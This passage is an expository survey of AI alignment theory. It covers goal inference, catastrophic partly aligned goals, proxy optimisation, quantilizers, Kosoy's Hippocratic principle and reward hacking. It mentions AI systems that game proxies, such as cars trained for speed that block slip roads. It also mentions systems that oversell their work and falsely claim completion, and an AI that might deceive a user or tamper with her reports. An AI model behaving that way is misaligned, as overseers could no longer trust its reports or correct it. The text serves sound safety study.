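Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity isn't enough reason to choose the first description. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Running that planner on that reward function gives the policy, so any such program needs only a little more code to produce a planner that always follows the policy and a reward of zero. This pair is the description based on habit, which is therefore never much longer than the shortest description of any kind. The description with the opposite goal is about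 as long as the one it reverses, because it only adds two minus signs.

The argument assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program, but the designer would already need to know the answer.

They also argue that a description people would find reasonable is probably much longer than the one based on habit, because it would have to record each human bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's goals and errors would have to specify the strength of the effect in each case. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues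 with them. This argument about length is a conjecture supported by examples, but the proof about habit and reversed goals doesn't depend on it.

Someone who only wants to predict the agent can often ignore the problem. In every environment, an agent that wants cures and chooses well behaves exactly like one with the opposite goal and the opposite planner, so both do the same harm. The difference matters once somebody changes the planner. Suppose the designers repair a fault in how the agent chooses. If the agent wanted patients to stay ill, it will now give treatment 0 to the patients with fixed blood pressure, and with the true model its harm will rise from 0 to 0.6.

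The problem also affects the evaluator's measure of harm, which depends on the utility of the people affected. If the evaluator infers that utility from their behaviour, she has to decide which of their choices are mistakes. A patient who keeps missing her pills may be forgetful, or she may not want them. A machine that makes sure she takes them helps her if she is forgetful but harms her if she doesn't want them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an observer who acts on the wrong reward function may do very badly. Whatever policy the observer follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes her loss at least half the worst possible loss.

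Their remedy is to add *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Bellot and colleagues make strong assumptions of this kind, namely that the agent maximises expected utility and that the observer can see the utility, so their bounds don't apply to an agent whose planner is unknown.

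### Narrowing the range

More assumptions about causes can tighten the bounds considerably. In the medical example, suppose that no unobserved factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. The patients who already had a blood pressure of 1 are then typical of everyone. Treatment 0 cured half of them and treatment 1 cured all, so the preference gap is exactly 0.5 and the observer can rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, which applies only among patients who share some observed feature, also tightens the bounds.

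In this example the assumption is false, because a patient's type affects both her blood pressure and her recovery. The true gap is 0.6, so the error would do little damage if the agent held the true model. It would do a lot of damage if the agent held the mistaken model, because the observer would confidently predict treatment 1 and the agent would give treatment 0. Even a true assumption about the world helps to predict the agent only if the agent shares it. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the agent the assumption, which works only if the agent then updates its model to match.

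Another way to learn about an agent's model is to observe the agent pursuing many different goals. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that any agent able to generalise across tasks with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. Better performance, or success at more complex goals, requires a more accurate model. This result is stronger than assuming that a model exists, but it doesn't overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it applies to agents known to be good at achieving the goals they are given. A predictive model of one environment may also leave open what the agent would expect after a change, which caused the problem in the medical example.

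An observer could also look inside the agent. Bellot and colleagues cite research on a language model that was trained on descriptions of moves in the board game Othello. The model developed internal representations of the board and used them to predict legal moves in positions it hadn't seen. Researchers disagree about whether such findings show that a program has beliefs, but for predicting harm, it matters more whether the findings are detailed enough. To tell the two medical models apart, the observer would need to find what the agent expects to happen to patients of types 2, 3 and 5 at a blood pressure of 1. Finding only a representation of blood pressure wouldn't be enough.

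Looking inside the agent would also reduce the ambiguity about its goals, since following a habit and searching for the best treatment are different computations. But the observer would still need a normative assumption to decide which parts of the computation to count as the goal and which as mistakes. Asking the agent what it would do is easier, but Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because an agent may not do what it says.

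## When partly aligned goals bound harm and when they do not

An evaluator who cannot find out exactly what an agent wants may still know that its goal is close to the intended one. A goal that is 99% right may keep harm small, depending on what the 99% measures and how strongly the agent optimises.

Let f(x) be the value people place on a state of the world x, from 0 to 1, and let g(x) be the value the agent places on it. Suppose g never differs from f by more than 0.01. If the agent picks x when people would have been best off with y, it must rate x at least as highly as y, so

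f(x) ≥ g(x) − 0.01 ≥ g(y) − 0.01 ≥ f(y) − 0.02.

People lose at most 0.02 compared with the best state, and so at most 0.02 compared with any baseline the agent could have matched. This limits the value shortfall but not counterfactual harm, because even an agent that only wants to save lives may give the treatment that kills allergic patients.

Now suppose that g is exactly right about 99% of states and could be anything for the rest. An agent that optimises strongly will look for the state it rates highest, which may be among the remaining 1%.

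### Goals that are right about most states

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents of this second kind. In its model, researchers train an agent, test whether its goal is similar enough to human values, and deploy it if it passes. The agent then changes how likely each state of the world is, to an extent limited by its *optimising power*, k. At k = 0 the probabilities are unchanged. As k rises, the average of g never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability is on states that the agent rates at or near the maximum.

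A goal has a *value ceiling* ν if the average human value in this limit is at or below ν for any starting probabilities and any optimiser of this kind. (Cross and colleagues write η, which here already denotes the degree of catastrophe.) People's regret is then at least the best possible value minus ν. The paper calls this difference the maximum regret, but by its own definition it is the minimum. If ν is the lowest value of any state, the goal is *catastrophic*.

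In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, |X|. The test requires that if someone picks a state at random, with all states equally likely, the chance that g differs from f is at most β. Two theorems give the conditions under which a catastrophic goal can pass:

- *Theorem 4.1.* If people do not value all states equally, and no state has the perfect value of 1, a catastrophic goal can pass if and only if β ≥ 1/|X|.
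- *Theorem 4.2.* If people's values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic goal can pass if and only if β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1)/|X|.

The proof of the first theorem takes f and changes the value of the worst state to 1. This one error can make a goal catastrophic even if, in a world of 100 states, the goal is right about the other 99. If β is below 1/|X|, the test allows no errors.

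Perfect states increase the number of errors a goal needs to be catastrophic. If the agent also rates a perfect state at 1, no state can outrank it, and some optimiser will end up there. A catastrophic goal must therefore misjudge every perfect state and at least one other, which takes 21 errors if 20 of the 100 states are perfect.

However, the protection is weaker than it looks, because a single error can make the worst state tie with the 20 perfect ones. One optimiser might divide the probability equally among the 21 and reach the worst state about 5% of the time, while another might always choose it. The goal doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic, which requires a bad result from every optimiser. The protection also depends on giving f and g the same maximum of 1. If the agent could rate the worst state at 2, one error would again be enough to make the goal catastrophic.

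### Two trains at a junction

Cross and colleagues illustrate the first theorem with two trains approaching a junction. An agent controls two switches, each of which sends one train straight on or makes it turn. If both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
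| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three states out of four, so it passes any test with β of at least 1/4. With seven switches there would be 128 states, and an agent with one wrong value would be right about more than 99% of them.

The harm done by the wrong value depends on k. Suppose the chance of a crash is 1% at the start and the other three states are equally likely. These starting probabilities are the baseline, and they give an average human value of 0.66. The table uses the *Boltzmann optimiser*, which makes the probability of each state proportional to its starting probability times exp(k × g).

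| Optimising power k | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash | 1% | 3% | 7% | 18% | 82% | 99.9% |
| Average human value | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| Value shortfall | 0 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.07 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

A weak optimiser does good on average, because it mostly moves probability from the slower routes to the fastest one. The shortfall becomes positive only once k reaches about 25. But the chance of a crash rises from the start, so an evaluator who looked only at the average up to k = 10 would see steady improvement and miss the growing danger.

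A goal with a low value ceiling need not do harm, because the ceiling is defined without a baseline. If the agent's only mistake were to rate "only train 2 turns" at 1, human value would end up at 0.7, which is that goal's ceiling. This is 0.2 below the best state but still higher than at the start.

### Continuous worlds

In a second version of the model, a state is a point in a box with any number of dimensions. The point could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms, for example. Both f and g are continuous, and each reaches 0 and 1 somewhere. A goal g passes the test if, for a state drawn from a probability density, the probability that g differs from f by more than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every f and any positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic goal passes this test.

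The proof adds a thin spike to f, so that the agent's value rises to 1 at the worst state and drops back to almost the same as people's close by. The construction also trims f's extreme values slightly and adds a thin dip elsewhere so that g still reaches 0. Because the test samples from a density, thinning the spike can make the chance of hitting it arbitrarily small. Researchers could avoid a total catastrophe by always checking the worst state, if there is only one and they know which it is, but goals with a ceiling just above 0 would still pass.

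A limit on how steeply values can change would rule out very thin spikes. Suppose neither f nor g can change by more than 5 per unit of distance, and α is 0.1. A catastrophic goal then has to disagree with people everywhere within 0.09 of some worst state. In one dimension, that region is at least 9% of the box, which uniform sampling would easily find. In ten dimensions, that minimum falls below one part in ten billion. The limit therefore helps in theory, but random sampling would still miss the disagreement in a world with many dimensions.

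### Goals that leave something out

The errors above are arbitrary, but designers often leave things out of a goal for a reason, such as because they are hard to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) assume that people care about several attributes of the world and that the agent's proxy goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the agent eventually has to reduce one attribute to increase another.

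Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. For illustration, suppose those two start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each.

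| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first trade-offs are worthwhile, but later ones give up more than they gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level.

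They also give an exact condition for unlimited losses, which applies when utility and resource use are both continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. For a level of utility u, take all the states that resources allow and that have utility of at least u, ignoring any lower limits on the attributes. The condition is that this set is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded, for every u. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that resources don't allow or that has utility below u.

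By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for every utility level u and every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that leaves out at least one attribute, fully optimising the proxy eventually takes utility to u or below whenever the lower limit on any one of the omitted attributes is low enough.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shares the general worry but thinks this model covers too few kinds of proxy. A proxy might include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, or it might track something people don't care about because it usually accompanies something they do care about. Neth's main objections are to compactness, which he considers both too weak and too strong.

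Compactness is too weak to guarantee a loss of utility, because lower limits on the variables may prevent one. In one example, utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither variable can be negative, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising the proxy always ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a utility of 4.25. Utility therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting state is x = y = 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is x = y = 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether the agent will do harm compared with the starting state.

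It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, and pursuing a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds when some attribute missing from the proxy starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. If optimizing the proxy then drives that attribute to its minimum, people must end up worse off. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but an evaluator can investigate whether it holds, for instance by asking whether any amount of advertising revenue could make up for a complete loss of community well-being.

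### Goals that include everything but weigh it wrongly

Cross and colleagues also study goals that depend on all the same attributes as human values and increase with each of them, but trade them off differently. An agent with such a goal ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. If the set of possible combinations is bounded, a goal with ceiling ν can pass this test if and only if some point on the frontier has a human value of ν or less. Partial agreement therefore guarantees that human value will not end up below its lowest value on the frontier.

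The paper gives the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Suppose that both are at least zero, that their squares add up to at most 1, and that people count satisfaction twice as much as meals. The best point on the frontier has a value of 2.24 to people. An agent that counts meals twice as much as satisfaction reaches 1.79, or 80% of the best. The worst point on the frontier, with the most meals and no satisfaction, has a value of 1, and some goal that increases with both attributes leads there.

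No goal of this type can make things worse in the long run if the restaurant starts at a value of 0.8, but some can if it starts at 1.5. The worst point on the frontier could be the worst possible state overall only if no other point were better or worse than it in every respect. Cross and colleagues say this can happen, but that sets of possibilities with such a point are not very natural.

### How much a designer has to communicate

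A designer might try to avoid all these errors by giving the agent more information. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues calculate a minimum amount that this would require. Their agent knows how its actions affect outcomes and maximises a fixed proxy reward that depends only on the outcome. The true reward of each outcome is between −1 and 1. Once the true rewards are known, the proxy provides no further information about the environment.

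The designer wants the average true reward to reach a safety threshold T. Let q be the primordial value (the best result of perfectly pursuing an uninformed goal) plus half the standard deviation of that result. The primordial value must be at least zero, and T must lie between q and the contemporary value (the best result of an uninformed policy). The theorem has three further conditions:

- the agent's average true reward is at least T;
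- the true rewards are statistically independent of the set of outcome probabilities that the agent could bring about;
- the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.

The proxy must then contain at least D/a bits of information about the true rewards, where

D = T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q)).

The factor D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number a measures attainability. In each possible environment, a fully informed agent could produce a given outcome with some maximum probability. We average this maximum over the environments for each outcome, and a is the largest of these averages. A designer who doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable has to describe roughly 1/a safe ones so that the agent can probably reach at least one.

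Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a program that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes. The formula alone can give a much smaller figure. With T = 0.5 and q = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a = 0.000001, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. The requirement becomes impractical only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or each outcome is extremely hard to attain.

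The third condition is also unrealistic, because it means that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes it by dividing outcomes into groups with the same reward, so that a now measures how easily the agent can reach a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones may be too. But if a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable in 0.1% of environments independently of the rest, the agent can reach at least one of them in 63% of environments, and 1/a falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. The minimum depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth.

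Limiting the agent's capability is another way to avoid catastrophe. Suppose the agent starts from the best uninformed policies and is penalised for favouring some of them over others. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can communicate, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength does better than those policies do on average. This holds if, with positive probability, some of the policies are truly better than others in the agent's environment. A little information is then enough to tilt the agent towards the better ones, while the penalty keeps it from searching for extreme outcomes. This result, too, only shows that a suitable proxy exists. A designer who already has a particular proxy can't conclude that weaker optimisation will make it beneficial.

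### Low error and high regret

When an agent learns its goal from data, the goal can lead to high regret even if its average error on similar data, which is how people usually judge it, is low. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that for a given source of data that covers every possibility, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some sources of data allow a goal with that error to lead to high regret.

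In the railway case, if crashes make up one in a thousand examples, rating a crash at 1 instead of 0 adds only 0.001 to the average error. An agent that then causes the crash has a regret of 0.9. The designers would need data with more crashes for an average error of 0.001 to rule this out.

An agent can have high regret without doing harm relative to a baseline. In Neth's example, the best utility is about 6.64 and the proxy leads to a utility of 4.25, so the regret is about 2.4 wherever the agent starts, even when people end up better off than they were.

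*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the proxy reward and the true reward as directions in space and measures their disagreement by the angle between them. In the restaurant example, the angle between the two sets of weights is about 37 degrees, and the agent achieves cos 37° = 80% of the best value. If designers can put a limit on the angle, they can work out when to stop optimising so that the true reward doesn't fall, whichever reward within that limit it is. They may stop too early, because beyond the stopping point almost surely only one of the possible true rewards would begin to fall, while most of the others would still be rising.

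### From existence to probability

None of these results gives the probability that training will produce a catastrophic goal. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that with a strict test most natural goals would agree well with human values. Their proof has a spike at the worst state because they chose to put it there.

To get a probability, we have to assume how errors arise. Suppose the best state has a value of 0.9, the agent judges it correctly, and each error gives a randomly chosen state a random value between 0 and 1. A single error has only a 10% chance of making a state look better than the best one, and even then that state is unlikely to be the worst. But with 44 errors, which is 1% of the states in a world of 4,400, the chance that at least one misjudged state looks better than the best one is about 99%. The agent would almost certainly end up in a state it had misjudged.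 That state would be about as good for people as one picked at random, so it would usually be terrible if most states are.

If errors were smaller or more orderly, the result could be quite different. Cross and colleagues mention that machine learning tends to favour simple functions, which might make isolated spikes unlikely. But simplicity again depends on the choice of programming language, so it doesn't determine how likely such spikes are without further assumptions about training.

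The conditions of the theorems are worth taking seriously. The worst states are rare and nobody wants to cause them, so designers can seldom test them, and an error there could easily survive. Neth points out that developers put AI systems under strong pressure to optimise and may deploy them on a very large scale. Some evidence also suggests that training leaves systems with imperfect goals. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. A goal of producing work that looks good would lead to this behaviour, but the behaviour alone doesn't prove that the systems have that goal.

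However, no real agent has unlimited optimising power or can reach every possible state, and people can change a goal that is going wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if people keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the agent leaves all the others alone, utility rises to its maximum. That requires knowing how much each attribute matters, and designers often use a proxy because they don't know this. Neth suggests the more modest policy of stopping the agent when things get worse, which works only if people notice in time and the agent lets them switch it off.

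Deployed systems may not be pursuing a fixed goal. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training before deployment, after which the system no longer explicitly optimises its reward, and they leave open when such systems are safe. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses a paper in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic argue that the most advanced systems will fail unpredictably rather than by coherently pursuing the wrong goal. Kinne thinks the claim needs closer scrutiny. If the claim is right, the theorems describe these systems poorly, but the systems could still be unsafe, because an agent with no stable goal can still cause a crash.

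Repeated training could in principle provide the missing probability. An evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without a catastrophic goal to be 95% confident that training produces one no more than once in 10,000 runs. Each run would also have to give the agent enough optimising power for a catastrophic goal to become apparent, in a setting where the agent could do no damage.

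## Limiting harm relative to a trusted policy

Designers who cannot rule out a faulty goal can still limit what the agent does in pursuit of it. For example, they can choose a policy whose risks they already accept, such as how a careful person would do the job, and limit how much more often the agent takes any given action than that policy would. This trusted policy then both restricts the agent and serves as the baseline for measuring its harm. But the agent is only useful if it departs from the trusted policy, and allowing larger departures weakens the protection.

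### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) is a simple agent of this kind. It ranks the actions that a trusted policy might take by how well they serve the agent's own goal, then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, suggested in its announcement of her idea, *New paper* (2015), that the trusted policy could be whatever a human would probably do. With q = 1, the agent imitates the trusted policy. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to always taking the best-scoring action that the trusted policy might take.

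Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer picks each action above the cut-off with probability D(a)/q and never picks those below it. An action on the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, which is at most D(a)/q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, a result that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. Now let c(a) be the expected cost of action a, where no cost is negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

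Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted policy. If the trusted policy has a 1% chance of disaster and q = 1/5, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most 5%. It reaches 5% only if every disastrous action ranks in the top fifth according to the agent's goal. Designers don't need to know which actions are disastrous or what is wrong with the goal for this limit to hold.

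In the railway example, the agent wrongly ranks a crash above everything else. Suppose the trusted policy causes a crash 1% of the time and is equally likely to produce each of the other three states.

| Fraction q | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/20 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| Average human value | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0 |

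The chance of a crash is always at its upper limit because the agent's ranking is almost as bad as it could be. Even so, a quantilizer with q = 1/3 does better than the Boltzmann optimiser at any strength. The Boltzmann optimiser's average value peaked at about 0.82, with a 6% chance of a crash.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest average score of any rule that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted policy does. A guarantee that covers every possible cost has to limit this ratio for every action, because if a rule makes an action t times as likely and only that action is costly, the expected cost is also t times as high. An agent that takes an action the trusted policy would never take therefore has no guarantee.

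A limit on harm doesn't ensure that people end up no worse off than under the trusted policy. Suppose their utility is the agent's score minus a hidden harm, and the trusted policy's average hidden harm is k. The quantilizer's average hidden harm could be as high as k/q, so people are guaranteed to be no worse off only if the average score rises by at least k/q − k. If the only hidden harm is a disaster that does 10 units of harm and has a 1% chance under the trusted policy, k is 0.1. With q = 1/5, the average score has to rise by at least 0.4.

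### When the bound is useless

If the trusted policy has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 1/5 could cause one every time. The same is true if the chance is 1% and q is 1/100.

The bound also fails if the cost can be negative. Suppose half of the trusted policy's actions leave a patient 1 unit better off than no treatment, and the other half leave her 1 unit worse off. The policy's average value shortfall relative to no treatment is 0, but a quantilizer with q = 1/2 might take only the harmful actions and have a shortfall of 1. The bound does apply to counterfactual harm, which is never negative, and in this example the expected harm rises only from 0.5 to 1. Carey proves that when the hidden part of people's utility can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the trusted policy has any guarantee.

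Repetition can be even more damaging. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular choices in a row, and the trusted policy makes each of them 20% of the time, so the whole sequence has about a one in ten million chance. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately with q = 1/5 could make all ten for certain. If it instead ranked whole sequences and picked from the top fifth, the chance of disaster would be at most about five in ten million. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Vanessa Kosoy has since extended the method to decisions with many steps, and her *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for finding the resulting policy.

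Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned forwards. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people controlling the simulations. On all three tasks, they did better by the designer's standard than agents that maximised the score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The programs only approximated true quantilizers, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they show that the guarantee may not carry over to an approximation.

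### The Hippocratic principle

In 2021, Kosoy proposed the *Hippocratic principle*, which limits harm to the user directly. Under it, an AI should not make things worse, in expectation by the user's beliefs, than if the user handled them alone. She argues that someone who has such an AI can either run it or keep thinking about better designs, and the principle implies that running it is at least as good, as far as that person can tell.

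Kosoy's formal version is that, for every T,

E_υ∼ζ[(E[V(T) | πᵘ, μ] − E[V(T) | πᵃ, μ])₊] ≤ ε.

The symbols have these meanings:

- υ is a universe, or one way the world and the user might be, and ζ is the AI's prior over universes;
- μ is the environment in that universe, which determines the results of actions;
- πᵘ is the user's policy in that universe, and πᵃ is the AI's policy;
- T is an event that marks when to measure the outcome, and it must be certain to happen eventually under any policy;
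- V(T) is the value of the state after T, from the user's point of view in that universe;
- ε is a small number, the most harm allowed.

The inner averages are over chance events within one universe. The formula takes the positive part once for each universe and then averages over universes. The left-hand side is therefore per-world harm, with the user acting alone as the baseline, and the principle requires it to be at most ε.

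The formula doesn't quite match the principle as stated in words, because the user's beliefs affect V but the outer average uses the AI's prior. In the earlier example with worlds A and B, the agent cures 10 more patients per hundred than the baseline in A and 5 fewer in B. If the AI gives the two worlds equal odds, per-world harm is 0.025, and the agent meets the condition for ε = 0.03. A user who thinks B has a 90% chance would calculate a per-world harm of 0.045 and a value shortfall of 0.035. She would expect to be better off without the AI, so Kosoy's argument for running it would fail.

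The gap is limited if the AI's prior is broad enough. If the prior gives every universe at least s times the probability that the user gives it, then the per-world harm, calculated with the user's beliefs, is at most ε/s. Here s is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

### Short steps scored by the user

An AI can satisfy the principle by always leaving the work to the user. To show that an AI that satisfies it can also be useful, Kosoy describes a protocol in which the AI and the user share one output, such as a keyboard. At each step, the AI either acts or lets the user act. The user keeps reporting how likely she is to have succeeded or failed by various times if she carries on alone. By watching her, the AI learns what she tends to do and how her reports change after she acts.

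An AI that did whatever led to the most optimistic reports would be dangerous, because it might drug the user, deceive her or tamper with the reports. Kosoy counts any such corruption as failure and uses quantilization to limit its probability. If the user's own policy leads to corruption with probability p, the AI's policy does so with probability at most p/q.

The limit is useful only if p is small. On a hard task, the user will probably fail in the end, so p could be 90% over the whole task, and most of the plans that seem to succeed might be ones that corrupt the reports. But she is unlikely to fail in the next hour. An early online summary of the protocol used the user's chance of eventual success. Steven Byrnes gives a better version in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, based on her chance of failing soon:

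1. The user reports at most a 1% chance of failing within the next hour.
2. The AI draws five courses of action for that hour from its model of what she might do.
3. It picks the one that it expects to leave her most optimistic.
4. If the expected gain outweighs the extra risk, it carries out that plan. Otherwise it lets her work.
5. After an hour, the process starts again.

Taking the best of five draws is a rough way to quantilize. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes it as simpler and almost as good. The limit is the same, since an action with a 1% chance of appearing in one draw has at most a 5% chance of appearing in five.

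Suppose the user has a 10% chance of eventual success on her own. If the AI takes over for an hour, there is at least a 95% chance that nothing goes badly wrong, and she then resumes work. The hour is sure to be worthwhile if the AI raises her chance of success in those cases above 10.5%, because 95% of 10.5% is about 10%. Her reports at the end of the hour are probably genuine, since there was little chance of corruption.

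The risk still adds up over many steps. If every step has a 5% chance of failure, each one has to raise her chance of success by about a twentieth of its previous value. Starting from 10%, her chance can rise this way at most 44 times without exceeding 100%. To continue beyond that, the AI would have to find safer steps or leave more of the work to her.

All this depends on the user being right about her short-term risk. If the real figure is 10% instead of 1%, the AI's chance of failure could be about 41% an hour, which is the chance that a 10% event happens at least once in five draws. Byrnes also assumes for simplicity that the AI's model of the user is accurate. A full proof would have to allow for errors in that model.

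### Objections to the protocol

An AI that samples from the user's policy can do only what the user might have done. If she has a one-in-a-million chance of typing out the solution to a problem in the next hour, the AI's chance is at most five in a million. Kosoy accepts this limit for the sake of safety, and adds that she used quantilization only to show that the principle can be satisfied. The principle allows any policy that keeps harm below ε, and there may be better ones if, for example, the AI can assume that the user is roughly rational.

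Users may also misjudge what is good for them. Chess programs beat people partly by making moves that people think are bad, and a player may approve of a strong move for the wrong reasons. Kosoy expects an AI that follows the protocol to play much better than its user but worse than an unrestricted program. She thinks people can often judge a result they couldn't have found themselves, and that extra information helps. For example, someone who knows that a program found a move by searching every possible continuation can trust the move without understanding why it is good.

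That is a reasonable answer where such a check exists. Approving something harmful is the more serious mistake. If a plan makes the user wrongly optimistic, and her estimate of the risk doesn't count such mistakes as failures, the protocol will favour that plan. The bound on corruption wouldn't help, because nobody has tampered with the reports.

Another critic argued that quantilizing repeatedly would let the AI move towards a goal of its own through steps that each looked harmless. Kosoy replied that the AI in her protocol chooses each step by the report it expects at the end of that step, not by a long-term goal. The critic accepted this, but pointed out that the protocol then relies heavily on the reports. If the user's judgement has a consistent bias, the AI may exploit it a little further with each step.

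Byrnes's more general doubt is that an AI able to predict the user better than she can predict herself would probably have to plan its own thinking, and might then pursue goals its designers never intended. He thinks that problem would have to be solved before anyone could prove the AI's predictions accurate. Kosoy compares her approach to cryptography, where a proof that a code is secure covers all attacks without listing them, as long as its assumptions hold. In her framework, unintended goals appear as hostile hypotheses in the AI's prior, so a proof would have to deal with those hypotheses.

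### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

A softer restriction is to subtract a penalty from the agent's score for behaving differently from a reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use such a policy to define *reward hacking*, which happens when an agent does well by the reward it was given but badly by the true one. Their definition has two parts:

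- The given reward is a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy.
- An agent that optimises this proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

The second condition means that the agent has a positive value shortfall, with the reference policy as the baseline. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, self-driving cars are meant to shorten everyone's journey on a motorway, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, journeys tend to be shorter when average speed is higher. But cars trained to maximise average speed block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars trying to join it wait indefinitely.

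Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent departs from the reference policy. To compute it, we divide how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the agent by how often it occurs under the reference policy, average this ratio over everything the agent does, and subtract 1.

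The limit follows from writing the proxy, in these units, as r times the true reward plus an error with variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. An agent can raise the average error by making some situations more common. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this increase to √((1 − r²) × χ²), so any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

For a quantilizer with q = 1/5 that makes a single decision, every action above the cut-off becomes five times as likely, so χ² = 4. If the proxy is normally distributed, picking from the top fifth raises it by 1.4 standard deviations. If the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.59 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the lower bound is −0.66 standard deviations, so the agent might do harm. The formula guarantees an improvement only if the correlation is above about 0.71.

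This suggests a penalty of √χ² times a strength that depends on r. Developers of chatbots more often penalise the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability of choosing an action to the reference policy's, averaged over the agent's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues have two criticisms of using KL divergence as the penalty.

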